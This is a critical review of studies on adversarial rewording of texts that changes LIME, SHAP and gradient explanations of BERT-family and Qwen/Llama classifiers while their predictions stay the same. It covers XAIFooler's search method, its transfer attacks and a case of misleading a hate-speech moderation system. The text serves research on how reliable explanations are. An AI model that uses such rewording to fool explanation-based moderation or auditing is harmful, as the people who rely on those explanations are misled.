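| Up to 10% | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 10–20% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 20–30% | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 30–40% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
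| 40–50% | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

For DistilBERT, replacing up to 10% of the words at random lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.79, and searching for the worst replacements lowered it by another 0.15. The search made less difference on news stories, where the correlation for DistilBERT with up to 10% of the words replaced was 0.65 with the search and 0.71 without it. After the search, only 62% of the words in the top half of the original explanation were still in the top half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

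Burger and colleagues make two criticisms of this experiment. The first is that Sinha and colleagues gave LIME only 500 samples per explanation, too few for stable results. They also didn't run LIME again on the unchanged texts, so nobody can subtract the noise from their results. A rough calculation shows how large it could be. If the true word weights in a text have a standard deviation of s, and sampling adds an independent error with a standard deviation of e to each weight, the correlation between two runs on the same text is about

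s² / (s² + e²)

In the simplified case described earlier, e was 0.018 with 500 samples and 0.0057 with 5,000. If s is 0.03, two runs with 500 samples have a correlation of about 0.74, lower than the 0.79 DistilBERT got from random rewording. With 5,000 samples, the correlation is about 0.97. Noise alone could therefore account for the first row of the "random" columns, although the value of s is a guess.

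Results for integrated gradients, which involves no random sampling, give some support to this criticism. When up to 10% of the words in film-review sentences were randomly replaced, DistilBERT's correlation was 0.80 under integrated gradients, almost the same as under LIME. On the news stories, its correlation was 0.86 under integrated gradients but only 0.71 under LIME, and RoBERTa's was 0.82 and 0.61. We would expect this if LIME's noise were worse on longer texts. But the retrained BERT scored lower on news under integrated gradients (0.63) than under LIME (0.72), so noise can't be the only difference between the methods.

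The second criticism is that ExplainFooler replaces the most important words, which would change any explanation. But Sinha and colleagues matched words by their position in the sentence, so the correlation doesn't change if "exasperating" replaces "tedious" and gets the same weight. The classifier may respond differently to the two words, though. In one of their examples, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick". DistilBERT still classifies it as negative, but its confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57, so a faithful explanation might have to change too.

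### Explanations without random sampling

In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) attacked saliency maps, integrated gradients and attention weights, but did not test LIME. Attention weights are numbers inside some networks that set how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing. None of these three methods draws random samples, so any change in the explanation must come from the change in the text.

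Ivankay and colleagues' program, TextExplanationFooler, blanks out each word in turn and ranks the words by how much this changes the explanation. Starting at the top of the ranking, it then tries 15 replacements for each word and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted category. They ran it on five datasets and six types of network, including BERT and RoBERTa. In every combination, it changed the explanations more than random replacements did.

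In a news story about Romania's efforts to attract an American military base, the program changed "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton", "location" to "places" and "Romania" to "Rumania". The network's probability for the category "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the explanations before and after the changes was −0.07. This example is less impressive than the low correlation makes it seem, because Clinton is a different politician. In a film review, the program changed "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage", and the correlation was 0.18.

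Ivankay and colleagues also found that a rewording designed for one network or explanation method often worked on others, though less well than one designed for the target and better than random replacement. They compiled a list of the program's most common replacements, such as "decent" for "good" and "cinematographic" for "movie", and applied it to new texts without consulting the network. This still changed the explanations more than random replacement did. An author who wanted to mislead a moderator therefore wouldn't necessarily need access to the moderator's classifier.

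Burger and colleagues object that this work assumes access to the classifier's internals. The attack uses only predictions and explanations, but the explanation methods need that access, so a user who can only query a classifier could not produce these explanations. A later attack is also meant to produce less noticeable changes. It alters explanations more than earlier attacks do, and with more fluent text, according to *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022).

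These experiments are good evidence that rewording can change an explanation even without sampling noise, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect is for LIME. A saliency map measures the network's slope at one text, while LIME averages the network's behaviour over thousands of fragments of the text, so LIME could be either more or less sensitive to a new word.

### How XAIFooler works

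Burger and colleagues designed their program, XAIFooler, to avoid both of the faults they found in ExplainFooler. Write d for the original text, d′ for the reworded one, and E for LIME's explanation. XAIFooler looks for the d′ that makes

similarity( E(d), E(d′) )

as small as possible, where RBO measures the similarity. The new text must meet four conditions:

- The classifier predicts the same category for d′ as for d.
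- The meaning of d′, as measured by a sentence encoder, is close enough to that of d.
- The number of replaced words stays within a fixed share of the text.
- The top k words of the original explanation are still in the text.

The paper gives two conflicting limits for the third condition. For an average film review, one would allow 23 replacements and the other 46. For the last condition, k is 5 for film reviews, 3 for symptom descriptions and 2 for the gender-bias tweets.

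XAIFooler first protects the top k words and common words such as "the" from replacement. It then deletes each of the other words in turn to measure how much the prediction changes, and starts replacing with the words that change it most. Burger and colleagues describe their method as changing the least important words, but this is only true in comparison with the protected ones.

XAIFooler then works down the list. Suppose the text is "The plot was slow but the acting was good", and LIME's top two words are "slow" and "good". If deleting "acting" changes the prediction more than deleting "plot", XAIFooler tries replacements for "acting" first. It runs LIME on each new version of the text and keeps the replacement that lowers the similarity most. If none lowers it, "acting" stays. XAIFooler then moves on to "plot" and doesn't return to "acting". This is called a greedy search because it takes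 the best option at each step, even if another choice would have led to a better result later.

Running LIME so many times is slow. With RoBERTa as the classifier, XAIFooler took an average of seven minutes for a tweet and more than nine for a film review.

### What happened to the top words

Burger and colleagues tested XAIFooler on DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa and compared it with four baselines. The first runs LIME again on the original text. The second replaces random words with random neighbours from the embedding. The other two work like XAIFooler but guide the search by location of mass or by the straight-line distance between the weights. The table shows the top-k overlap, which is the average share of the top k words that stayed in the top k.

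| Texts | Classifier | LIME run again | Random replacement | Location of mass | Straight-line distance | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (k = 5) | DistilBERT | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| | BERT | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Symptoms (k = 3) | DistilBERT | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| | BERT | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
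| | RoBERTa | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Tweets (k = 2) | DistilBERT | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| | BERT | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

For BERT on film reviews, an average of 4.2 of the top five words stayed in the top five when LIME ran again, and 3.6 stayed after XAIFooler reworded the text. Re-running LIME therefore replaced about 0.8 words on average, and rewording replaced about 0.6 more. Across all nine rows, the average overlap is 0.85 on a re-run and 0.73 after rewording.

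The effect is larger on measures that depend on how the explanation ranks the words. In the same example, the paper's measure of how far the top words moved in the ranking doubled, from 5.66 to 11.44, and the average rank correlation among the top words fell from about 0.52 to 0.31. Over all the texts and classifiers, rank movement rose by 128% while overlap fell by only about 15%, so most of the top words remained, but often in a different order.

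For tweets, the simpler straight-line distance reduced overlap as much as RBO or slightly more. But it produced less natural texts, with an average perplexity of about 550 to 580, compared with 350 to 370 for XAIFooler's.

The texts XAIFooler produces are also less natural than the originals. Perplexity roughly doubled for film reviews and tweets, and rose from 12 to between 39 and 49 for descriptions of symptoms. Some of the change in the explanations may therefore be the classifier's reasonable response to odd language.

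### How much of the change comes from the rewording?

The repeat-run baseline is a major improvement on the earlier experiment with LIME, but subtracting it from XAIFooler's result probably overstates the effect of rewording. One reason is that XAIFooler must produce a text in which at least one of the top k words has fallen in rank, while the repeat runs include cases where nothing changed.

XAIFooler also keeps the least similar of many explanations, which favours unlucky draws of LIME's random samples, as in the continuity test. Suppose LIME runs again on an unchanged review, and all of the top five words stay the same 35% of the time, four 45% of the time, and three 20% of the time. On average, 4.15 of the five words stay the same, or 0.83, as in the BERT example. If someone ran LIME five times on the unchanged review and reported only the worst result, the average would be 3.33 words,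 or 0.67. That is lower than the 0.72 XAIFooler reached with rewording.

These percentages are invented, and the real ones could be less spread out. XAIFooler also selects texts by RBO rather than top-k overlap, which should weaken the effect. Burger and colleagues don't report a fair comparison, which would run LIME on the original text as many times as XAIFooler runs it on reworded ones and keep the worst result.

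Their ablation test, which replaces parts of XAIFooler with random choices, suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. These are averages over all the texts and classifiers:

| Order of words | Choice of replacement | Top-k overlap | Sentence similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.79 | 0.85 | 259 |
| Random | Greedy | 0.79 | 0.91 | 123 |
| Most influential first | Greedy | 0.73 | 0.89 | 157 |

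Both greedy versions pick the worst of many noisy explanations, so sampling noise should lower the overlap in both. Yet overlap was lower when the search began with the words that influence the classifier most. Sampling noise can't easily explain this difference, which suggests that at least part of XAIFooler's effect comes from the words it replaces.

The random-replacement baseline is more relevant in practice because it measures how much the explanation changes when nobody is trying to change it. For film reviews and symptoms, random replacement lowered the average overlap by only about 0.02 compared with a re-run, even though its texts were no closer in meaning to the originals than XAIFooler's. For tweets, it lowered overlap by 0.14, but replacing a few words changes a much larger share of such a short text. The baseline's description also doesn't mention protecting the top words, and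 replacing one automatically removes it from the list.

In seven of the nine rows, texts reworded by the baseline that uses location of mass kept more of the top words than a re-run on the original text did. Rewording a text shouldn't make LIME's sampling steadier, so the two conditions can't be quite comparable. One possible reason is that a text keeps its original explanation when the search accepts no replacement, which would count as a perfect match. If the same thing happened in XAIFooler's own results, they would understate its effect, whereas the selection of unlucky draws overstates it.

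### Joint pain and hate speech

The strongest case in the paper is the patient with the rash, where two replacements moved "joint" from third place to eleventh. Both replacements keep the meaning, and neither of the replaced words describes a symptom. "Joint" was one of the three protected words, so it didn't fall because the program had replaced it. The paper gives no repeat run for this text, but a fall of eight places is well beyond the 1.3 to 3.1 that its measure of rank movement averaged when LIME ran again on descriptions of symptoms.

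Burger and colleagues also tried XAIFooler on 300 tweets that a classifier flagged as hate speech. The top-2 overlap fell to 0.78, while sentence similarity stayed above 0.9. They conclude that an attacker could make a moderation system give the correct prediction for the wrong reasons. Again, they don't report a re-run for these tweets, but the overlap on a re-run for the gender-bias tweets was between 0.87 and 0.93. If the two datasets behave alike, much of the drop to 0.78 probably comes from the rewording.

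The example from this test, the post in which "thinking" rose to first place, is weaker than the one about joint pain. "Liberals" fell from first to second and "israeli" from third to fourth, but only because "thinking" moved above them. A moderator would see an irrelevant word at the top of the list but would still see "liberals" right below it.

### Later tests

In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) reran XAIFooler's search on DistilBERT, using batches of 50 texts and counting a success whenever similarity fell below a set threshold. They left out film reviews, which would have taken about 125 days on one graphics card.

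Their success rates are easiest to interpret for RBO with p = 0.5, where two lists score at most 0.5 if their top words differ and about 0.69 or more if the top word is the same. A success at the 50% threshold therefore means that the top word changed. This happened for 40% of tweets and 24% of symptom descriptions. Burger and Walter got 45% and 22% with the same search on about 20 texts of each kind, but the teams overlap, so this is not an independent replication. In most texts, then, the search did not change the top word, and in some of the others it might have changed on a re-run anyway.

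Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer classifiers, mostly without LIME, in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They prompted four general-purpose language models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families to classify texts, and compared them with BERT and RoBERTa. They explained each prediction by deleting one word at a time and recording how much the probability of the predicted category fell. They then altered the texts, without searching for harmful changes, and counted how often the top word changed.

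| Alteration | BERT and RoBERTa | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms or back-translation | about 3% | about 2% |
| Shuffling nearby words | 69% | 22% |
| Deleting words | 83% | 20% |

The figures for synonyms and back-translation fit the earlier finding that ordinary rewording has little effect on the explanations of longer texts. The back-translation figures are surprisingly low, given that back-translation can change the wording of a whole text. A text that comes back from translation unchanged can't produce a different explanation with this method, so the rate depends heavily on how much the texts changed.

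Across all types of alteration, the top word changed in 47% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, and in 12.5% for the language models. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues counted only cases where the prediction stayed the same. But their program picks the leftmost word when several tie for first place. If a language model is so confident that deleting any one word makes no difference, every word ties at zero and the program always picks the first word in the text. The explanation would then look stable while containing no information, and counting only unchanged predictions wouldn't reveal the problem.

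Zhang and colleagues used LIME only on BERT, for 180 cases from a film-review dataset. The top word changed in 74% of these cases, compared with 59% for the method that deletes one word at a time. LIME's average top-5 similarity, the number of words the two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both, was 0.513. This corresponds to keeping about 3.4 of the five words, close to the 3.6 that XAIFooler left in BERT's explanations of film reviews. Zhang and colleagues didn't search for damaging changes, but their cases aren't limited to rewordings that keep the meaning, and they don't report how much LIME's explanations vary when it is run again on the same text.

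In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used paraphrases, but with SHAP instead of LIME. Their stability score compares explanations of different texts that have the same label, such as two positive reviews. Two people can like a film for different reasons, so a low score doesn't show that rewording changed either explanation.

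A search found no study that measures how LIME's explanations of newer language models change under rewording. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the top word might change less often for these models than for BERT. But their main method avoids LIME's random sampling, and a classifier whose predictions are stable when one word is missing may still give erratic predictions when half the words are missing.

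## How much do the results depend on how they are scored and searched for?

XAIFooler's search changed the top word in 40% of tweets and 24% of symptom descriptions when it measured similarity by RBO with p = 0.5. In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger and colleagues ran the same search at the same threshold with other measures, and it succeeded on anywhere from none to all of the tweets, depending on the measure.

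### One pair of explanations, many scores

A patient describes heartburn, stomach pain, vomiting and a feeling of choking at meals. The search changed "a lot of heartburn" to "a lots of heartburn" and "vomit" to "puked". LIME's top six words before and after were:

| Rank | Original text | Weight | Reworded text | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | 1.77 | heartburn | 2.16 |
| 2 | eat | 0.59 | choking | 0.35 |
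| 3 | vomit | 0.35 | puked | 0.34 |
| 4 | choking | 0.26 | eat | 0.33 |
| 5 | feel | 0.17 | like | 0.11 |
| 6 | lot | 0.15 | pain | 0.09 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of words that two lists share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. These lists share "heartburn", "eat" and "choking" out of nine distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/9, or 0.33. Word order doesn't affect the score, so a list and its reverse score 1. Losing the top word also lowers the score no more than losing the last one.

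Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word moved. "Eat" and "choking" each moved two places. A word missing from the new list has no new place, so Burger and colleagues count it as having moved half the length of the list, which is three places here. Three words are missing, so the total is 4 + 3 × 3 = 13 out of a maximum of 18, and the similarity is 1 − 13/18, or 0.28. The missing words account for 9 of the 13, and if they added nothing, the similarity would be 0.78. The footrule ignores where in the list a word moves, so a fall from first place to third counts the same as a fall from tenth to twelfth.

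Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of words in the two lists. Among the three shared words, only "eat" and "choking" swapped places, so two of the three pairs are still in order. The standard version ignores words that appear in only one list and counts a swap at the top the same as a swap at the bottom.

The formula that Burger and colleagues print as Kendall's tau is a different measure, better called "position matching". It counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. Here only the first position matches, so the similarity is 1/6, or 0.17. This measure is much harsher than Kendall's tau. If the last of five words moves to the front, no position matches, although six of the ten pairs of words are still in order.

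RBO compares the lists at one depth after another. Write A_d for the share of the top d words that the lists have in common, and D for the length of the lists. Then

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d + p^D A_D, with the sum running from d = 1 to D

With p = 0.5, agreement on the top word gets half the total weight, agreement on the top two gets a quarter, on the top three an eighth, and so on. In the heartburn example, the six values of A_d are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4, 3/5 and 1/2. These give an RBO of 0.75, two-thirds of which comes from the unchanged top word.

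All four measures ignore the size of LIME's weights. In the new list, the words in second, third and fourth place have weights of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.33. Another run could easily put them in a different order, but the measures that use ranks treat their order as reliable.

Burger and colleagues therefore also tested weighted versions of Jaccard, the footrule and position matching, in which words with larger weights in the original explanation count for more. They refer readers to earlier work for the formulas. The simplest version of weighted Jaccard is the share of the original weight that belongs to the surviving words, here 2.62 out of 3.29, or 0.80.

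The published scores for this pair cover the complete lists, in which "feel" and "lot" survive below sixth place:

| Measure | Top six words | Complete lists, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Position matching (printed as Kendall's tau) | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
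| Weighted Jaccard | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Without common words such as "have", the reworded text has ten different words. One match in ten positions gives the published 0.10, so the researchers' program probably used their printed formula.

Reproducing these scores requires the full RBO formula, but Burger and colleagues' January 2025 paper prints it without its last term. With the printed version, two identical ten-word lists would score only 0.65 at p = 0.9, so a published score of 0.74 would be impossible.

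The original XAIFooler experiment had two alternatives to RBO, straight-line distance and location of mass. They have the opposite weakness, because they use the weights and may not show whether the ranking has changed. Burger and colleagues give the example of three words whose weights rise from 3, 2 and 1 to 4, 3 and 2. The distance is 1.7, but the ranking is the same. In another of their examples, five weights change from 1, 0, 5, 0 and 1 to 1.3, 1.2, 2, 1.2 and 1.3. The location of mass stays in the middle, although the middle word loses more than half of its weight.

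They chose RBO partly because it helps a search make progress. When they shuffled a list of 50 features 50,000 times and compared the top five before and after, the Jaccard, Kendall and Spearman similarities were zero for more than half of the shuffles. If every score is zero, the scores don't show whether the search's last replacement helped. RBO still gave small, varied scores because it gives some weight to words below fifth place.

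### The measure decides the success rate

Burger and colleagues ran the search with nine measures and four success thresholds, using a batch of 50 texts for each combination. The table shows how often the search succeeded.

| Measure | Symptoms, 30% threshold | Symptoms, 40% | Symptoms, 50% | Symptoms, 60% | Tweets, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position matching | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
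| Jaccard | 6% | 52% | 98% | 100% | 88% |
| Footrule | 18% | 58% | 92% | 100% | 83% |
| Weighted position matching | 42% | 48% | 72% | 84% | 74% |
| Weighted footrule | 4% | 28% | 60% | 94% | 43% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 6% | 18% | 24% | 24% | 40% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 30% | 29% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 28% | 7% |
| Weighted Jaccard | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 0% |

At the 50% threshold, LIME looks completely unstable on symptom descriptions when scored by position matching and almost perfectly stable when scored by weighted Jaccard. Small differences in the table mean little, because a measured rate of 24% is 12 of 50 texts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance.

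Burger and colleagues attribute the perfect success rate of position matching to LIME's sampling noise and call the measure useless for this purpose. The formula also contributes, because one word that moves up the list can push every word below it out of position. The search needed to replace only about 4% to 6% of the words in a symptom description, or one or two words. Running LIME again on the unchanged text would probably count as a success in many cases.

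Jaccard's high success rate has a more mechanical cause. Any word the search replaces must disappear from the list, whatever the classifier does. Replacing a third of the words in a list lowers Jaccard to 0.5, even if every replacement gets exactly the rank and weight of the word it replaced.

On symptom descriptions, the search replaced an average of 17% of the words to get below the 50% threshold. Replacing so few words can be enough because LIME's explanations in the published examples leave out common words. The explanation for the text about dogs and tennis lists only eight of its sixteen words. If that is typical, replacing 17% of a text replaces about a third of its explanation.

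The same text shows how differently Jaccard and RBO respond. One rewording changed only "play" to "toy", and "tennis" moved ahead of "dogs" to become the top word. Another also changed "love", "helpful" and "fetching". RBO with p = 0.5 depends mostly on the top word, so it was 0.29 after the single replacement and 0.27 after all four. Jaccard, calculated from the printed lists, fell from 0.78 to 0.33 because it depends only on how many words changed.

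Weighted Jaccard does not reflect the change in the top word. "Play" had a weight of only 0.07 out of a total of 5.96, so replacing it leaves a similarity of 0.99 under the simple version of the formula. "Dogs" and "balls" together had 79% of the original weight, so weighted Jaccard stays high as long as both words remain in the text, however far they fall in the ranking. The low success rate measured with weighted Jaccard is therefore weak evidence that LIME is stable.

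The choice of measure also affects how much the search changes the text. At the 50% threshold, symptom descriptions kept an average sentence similarity of 0.92 when the search used RBO with p = 0.5, compared with 0.86 for Jaccard and 0.80 for weighted Jaccard. The search replaced 5% of the words when using RBO and 21% when using weighted Jaccard.

### What a threshold means

When p = 0.5, no two lists can have an RBO between 0.5 and about 0.69, so the success rates at the 50% and 60% thresholds are the same.

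If the top two words swap places, RBO is between about 0.39 and 0.5. If the first word changes and the top two are not simply swapped, RBO is 0.375 or less. Among the successes at the 60% threshold, the median score was 0.46 for symptom descriptions and 0.43 for tweets, so in at least half of these successes the top two words had swapped places. A user who reads five to ten words might not care about that change, and two words with nearly equal weights could easily swap on another run.

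A score below 0.3 rules out a simple swap. The search got that low for 6% of symptom descriptions and 12% of tweets.

With p = 0.9, the problem is reversed. Suppose a text has ten words and LIME ranks them in exactly the opposite order after a change. RBO is still 0.51, because the lists contain the same words and p = 0.9 spreads the weight far down the list. Thresholds of 30%, 40% and 50% are out of reach unless the search also replaces some of the words, so the absence of successes at 30% and 40% shows very little about LIME. (Burger and Walter describe the effect of p the wrong way round in their later paper. A value near 1 gives the top words less influence.)

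Burger and colleagues stopped at 60% because scores near 70% are close to LIME's ordinary variation on some datasets. But a single threshold can't suit all nine measures when position matching gives one pair of lists 0.10 and weighted Jaccard gives the same pair 0.90. It would be better to run LIME repeatedly on unchanged texts and set a separate threshold for each measure, for example at the score that only 5% of re-runs fall below.

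Some successes hardly matter, such as the one for the patient with headaches. Burger and Walter report that the similarity was 22.1% by the weighted footrule after the search replaced seven words, so the text passed the strictest threshold. But "headaches" stayed first, with its weight rising from 2.80 to 3.06, and "sensitivity" stayed second. No other word had a weight above 0.3. By RBO with p = 0.5, the two explanations are about 89% similar, and a doctor would learn the same thing from either.

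### Giving credit for synonyms

Burger (2025) proposes synonym weighting in *Improving Robustness Estimates in Natural Language Explainable AI*. This method matches each replaced word with its replacement and gives the pair partial credit. Burger revised the work in December 2025 and retitled it *Quantifying True Robustness*. In the January 2025 paper, Burger and colleagues combine synonym weighting with the comparison of measures and give the formulas.

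Write s for the similarity in meaning between a word and its replacement, from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for identical ones. Weighted in this way, Jaccard becomes

(number of shared words + sum of s over the replaced words) / (number of different words in both lists)

For the lists "good, film" and "good, movie", ordinary Jaccard is 1/3. If s is 0.9 for "film" and "movie", the new score is 1.9/3, or 0.63. Even perfect synonyms would only bring it to 0.67, because the denominator still counts "film" and "movie" as two words.

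Burger did not run a new search. The new formulas were applied to the pairs of explanations that the old search had already produced, which gives these success rates at the 60% threshold:

| Measure | Symptoms, ordinary | Symptoms, with synonym weighting | Tweets, ordinary | Tweets, with synonym weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 100% | 18% | 100% | 5% |
| Footrule | 100% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
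| Position matching | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 28% | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 30% | 26% | 40% | 33% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 24% | 24% | 40% | 40% |

Burger and colleagues conclude that ordinary Jaccard and the footrule greatly exaggerate LIME's instability and that findings based on them deserve suspicion. This seems right, but the table doesn't prove that most of the replacements were synonyms, or that the 24% for RBO is genuine instability.

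For Jaccard, a small credit for synonyms is enough to turn a success into a failure. The search stopped as soon as similarity fell below 0.60, so its successes on symptom descriptions averaged only slightly less, at 0.56. Similarity is 0.56 when about 28% of the words in a list have changed. Synonym weighting raises that score to 0.56 + 0.22s, where s is the average credit per changed word, so an s of 0.18 brings it back to 0.60.

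Even words that aren't synonyms can get that much credit. The 2025 paper takes s from a GloVe word embedding that represents each word with 25 numbers. Burger and colleagues acknowledge that even "good" and "frog" will probably have some similarity in an embedding. GloVe also lacks the adjustment that pushes antonyms apart, so a harmful replacement such as "hips" for "knees" could get as much credit as a harmless one.

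The footrule's fall to zero may have little to do with synonyms. The ordinary version adds half the length of the list to the distance for every replaced word. The new version adds the number of places between the word and its replacement, divided by s. If the two words have the same rank, the result is zero whatever the value of s, so replacing "good" with "frog" adds nothing as long as "frog" takes the same place in the list. Burger and colleagues were surprised enough by the result to try other penalties for missing words, which changed the similarity by 5% at most. But those penalties apply only to words that have no match, so the test does not address this problem.

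RBO with p = 0.5 couldn't have changed much at this threshold. Its successes are texts in which a different word came first. If the original top word is still in the text, the new top word can't be matched to it as a replacement, and matches further down can't lift the score above 0.5. The 24% therefore stays steady because of how the score is calculated, and it doesn't show whether another run of LIME would produce the same new order.

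Synonym weighting had some effect on the results it could change. At the 40% threshold, it lowered the success rate for RBO with p = 0.5 from 18% to 14% on symptom descriptions and from 26% to 17% on tweets.

Using the old search also makes the new success rates underestimate what an attacker could achieve. A search guided by the weighted score would have continued past an ordinary Jaccard of 0.56 until it ran out of acceptable replacements, and might have succeeded on more than 18% of the texts.

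### A wider search

Burger and Walter replaced XAIFooler's greedy search with a genetic algorithm, hoping to change an explanation with fewer replacements. The algorithm makes ten altered copies of the text, discards the half whose explanations have changed least, and creates new texts by joining the beginning of one remaining text to the end of another. It then makes further random replacements and repeats the process for up to ten generations. This took about three and a half times as long per text as the greedy search.

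The experiment was small. Burger and Walter planned to use 20 texts for each combination of measure and threshold. But the published percentages fit groups of 17 to 23 texts, so the two searches may not have used exactly the same texts.

Using RBO with p = 0.5 and a 50% threshold, the genetic search succeeded on 50% of symptom descriptions and the greedy search on 22%. With groups this small, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The greedy search also succeeded on only 24% in the larger study, which makes a real improvement more likely. On tweets, the two searches were almost equal, at 47% and 45%.

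The genetic search helped more with some of the measures on which the greedy search had done poorly. With weighted Jaccard at the 60% threshold, it succeeded on 29% of tweets and the greedy search on none. It occasionally did worse, as with weighted position matching at the 30% threshold, where it succeeded on 53% of tweets and the greedy search on 65%.

The searches often needed to replace only one word to succeed. In the tweets where they succeeded by RBO with p = 0.5 at the 50% threshold, both replaced an average of 7% of the words, or about one word per tweet. On symptom descriptions, the genetic search replaced 8% of the words and the greedy search 4%. These two averages are not directly comparable, because the genetic search also succeeded on a larger share of the texts, and the additional ones were probably harder to change.

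Some of these successes are less dramatic than they sound. Burger and Walter show two symptom descriptions in which each search needed only one replacement, such as changing "really sick" to "truly sick". The four final scores lie between 0.429 and 0.491, a range that only a swap of the top two words can produce.

### Picking the worst of many noisy explanations

A longer search is also more likely to find a large change caused by sampling noise. The same bias affects XAIFooler's comparison with a single re-run, and its size depends on how many explanations the search examines.

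Suppose that LIME's top word differs from the original one with probability q on any run, whatever the wording. If the search looks at m explanations, the chance that at least one has a different top word is

1 − (1 − q)^m

| Chance of a different top word on one run (q) | 10 explanations | 50 explanations | 100 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

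Burger and colleagues report that XAIFooler took an average of 242.5 seconds per symptom description with DistilBERT. They don't say how many explanations it generated in that time, but if each took five seconds, there were nearly 50. With that many, a top word that changed on one run in 200 would be enough to produce a success rate of 22%.

Real texts differ in how close their top words are in weight. Suppose the top two words are nearly tied in a fifth of texts and change places on 20% of runs, while in the other texts they never do. A single re-run would change the top word in 4% of all texts. A search through 50 explanations would change it in nearly all of the near-ties, or about 20% of all texts. The researcher might attribute the rise from 4% to 20% to the new wording, even though the wording had no effect.

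These numbers are invented, and the XAIFooler ablation test suggests that the choice of words matters. But no published result separates the two effects. The same mechanism could explain part of the genetic search's higher success rate, since that search took three and a half times as long and presumably generated many more explanations.

The failures are easier to interpret. The greedy search failed to change the top word in 76% of symptom descriptions. If a text's top word changed on 6% of runs, it would stay the same in all 50 of 50 explanations less than 5% of the time. So if the search did examine dozens of explanations for each description, its failures are good evidence that LIME's top word was steady for most of these texts, both when LIME drew new samples and when the search replaced other words.

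A fair baseline would run LIME on the original text as many times as the search did, to show how much of the change comes from the wording. If the search changed the top word in 24% of texts and the re-runs changed it in 20%, rewording would account for only about four percentage points. It would roughly double the computing time.

A check that takes less computation is to explain the finished text again with fresh samples. XAIFooler's printed algorithm doesn't do this. It returns the explanation and similarity score it kept during the search, which may have been selected partly because of sampling noise. One could run LIME 20 times on the original text about the winter rash and 20 times on the reworded one. If "joint" stayed near third place in the first set and near eleventh in the second, sampling noise couldn't explain the change.

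## Does the instability come from LIME or from the classifier?

Ruling out sampling noise would not show that LIME was wrong about the patient with the winter rash. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" may have made the classifier rely less on "joint", even though it still predicted peptic ulcers. In that case, LIME was accurate when it moved "joint" from third place to eleventh, and the instability came from the classifier.

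Burger and colleagues call the source of LIME's instability "yet undetermined" and ask whether some classifiers amplify it, but they leave both questions to future work. Their re-runs on unchanged texts provide some evidence that the classifier contributes. For symptom descriptions, their measure of how far the top words moved was 3.09 with RoBERTa and 1.30 with DistilBERT, though the texts and LIME's settings were the same. For the short texts from the gender-bias dataset, RoBERTa had the lowest figure of the three classifiers, at 0.44. Random draws matter less when a classifier's behaviour is close to a sum of word effects, so the classifier partly determines how much noise they add.

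### What an unchanged label leaves open

XAIFooler requires the classifier to choose the same category for both texts. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that requiring the same category is a very weak constraint, because a neural network compresses a complicated calculation into a few categories. With two categories, even random reasoning would give both texts the same label half the time. They apply this argument to ExplainFooler's test of LIME and integrated gradients, where the explanation might have changed because the classifier's reasoning did.

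Human judgement of which words matter is a poor guide to which words affect a classifier. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then replaced the questions with empty strings. The model kept its original answer in 64% of cases, usually losing less than 0.1 in confidence. A model that can answer without the question can also change its output when a word is replaced by a synonym, even if no reader would notice the difference.

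### One rewording, two classifiers

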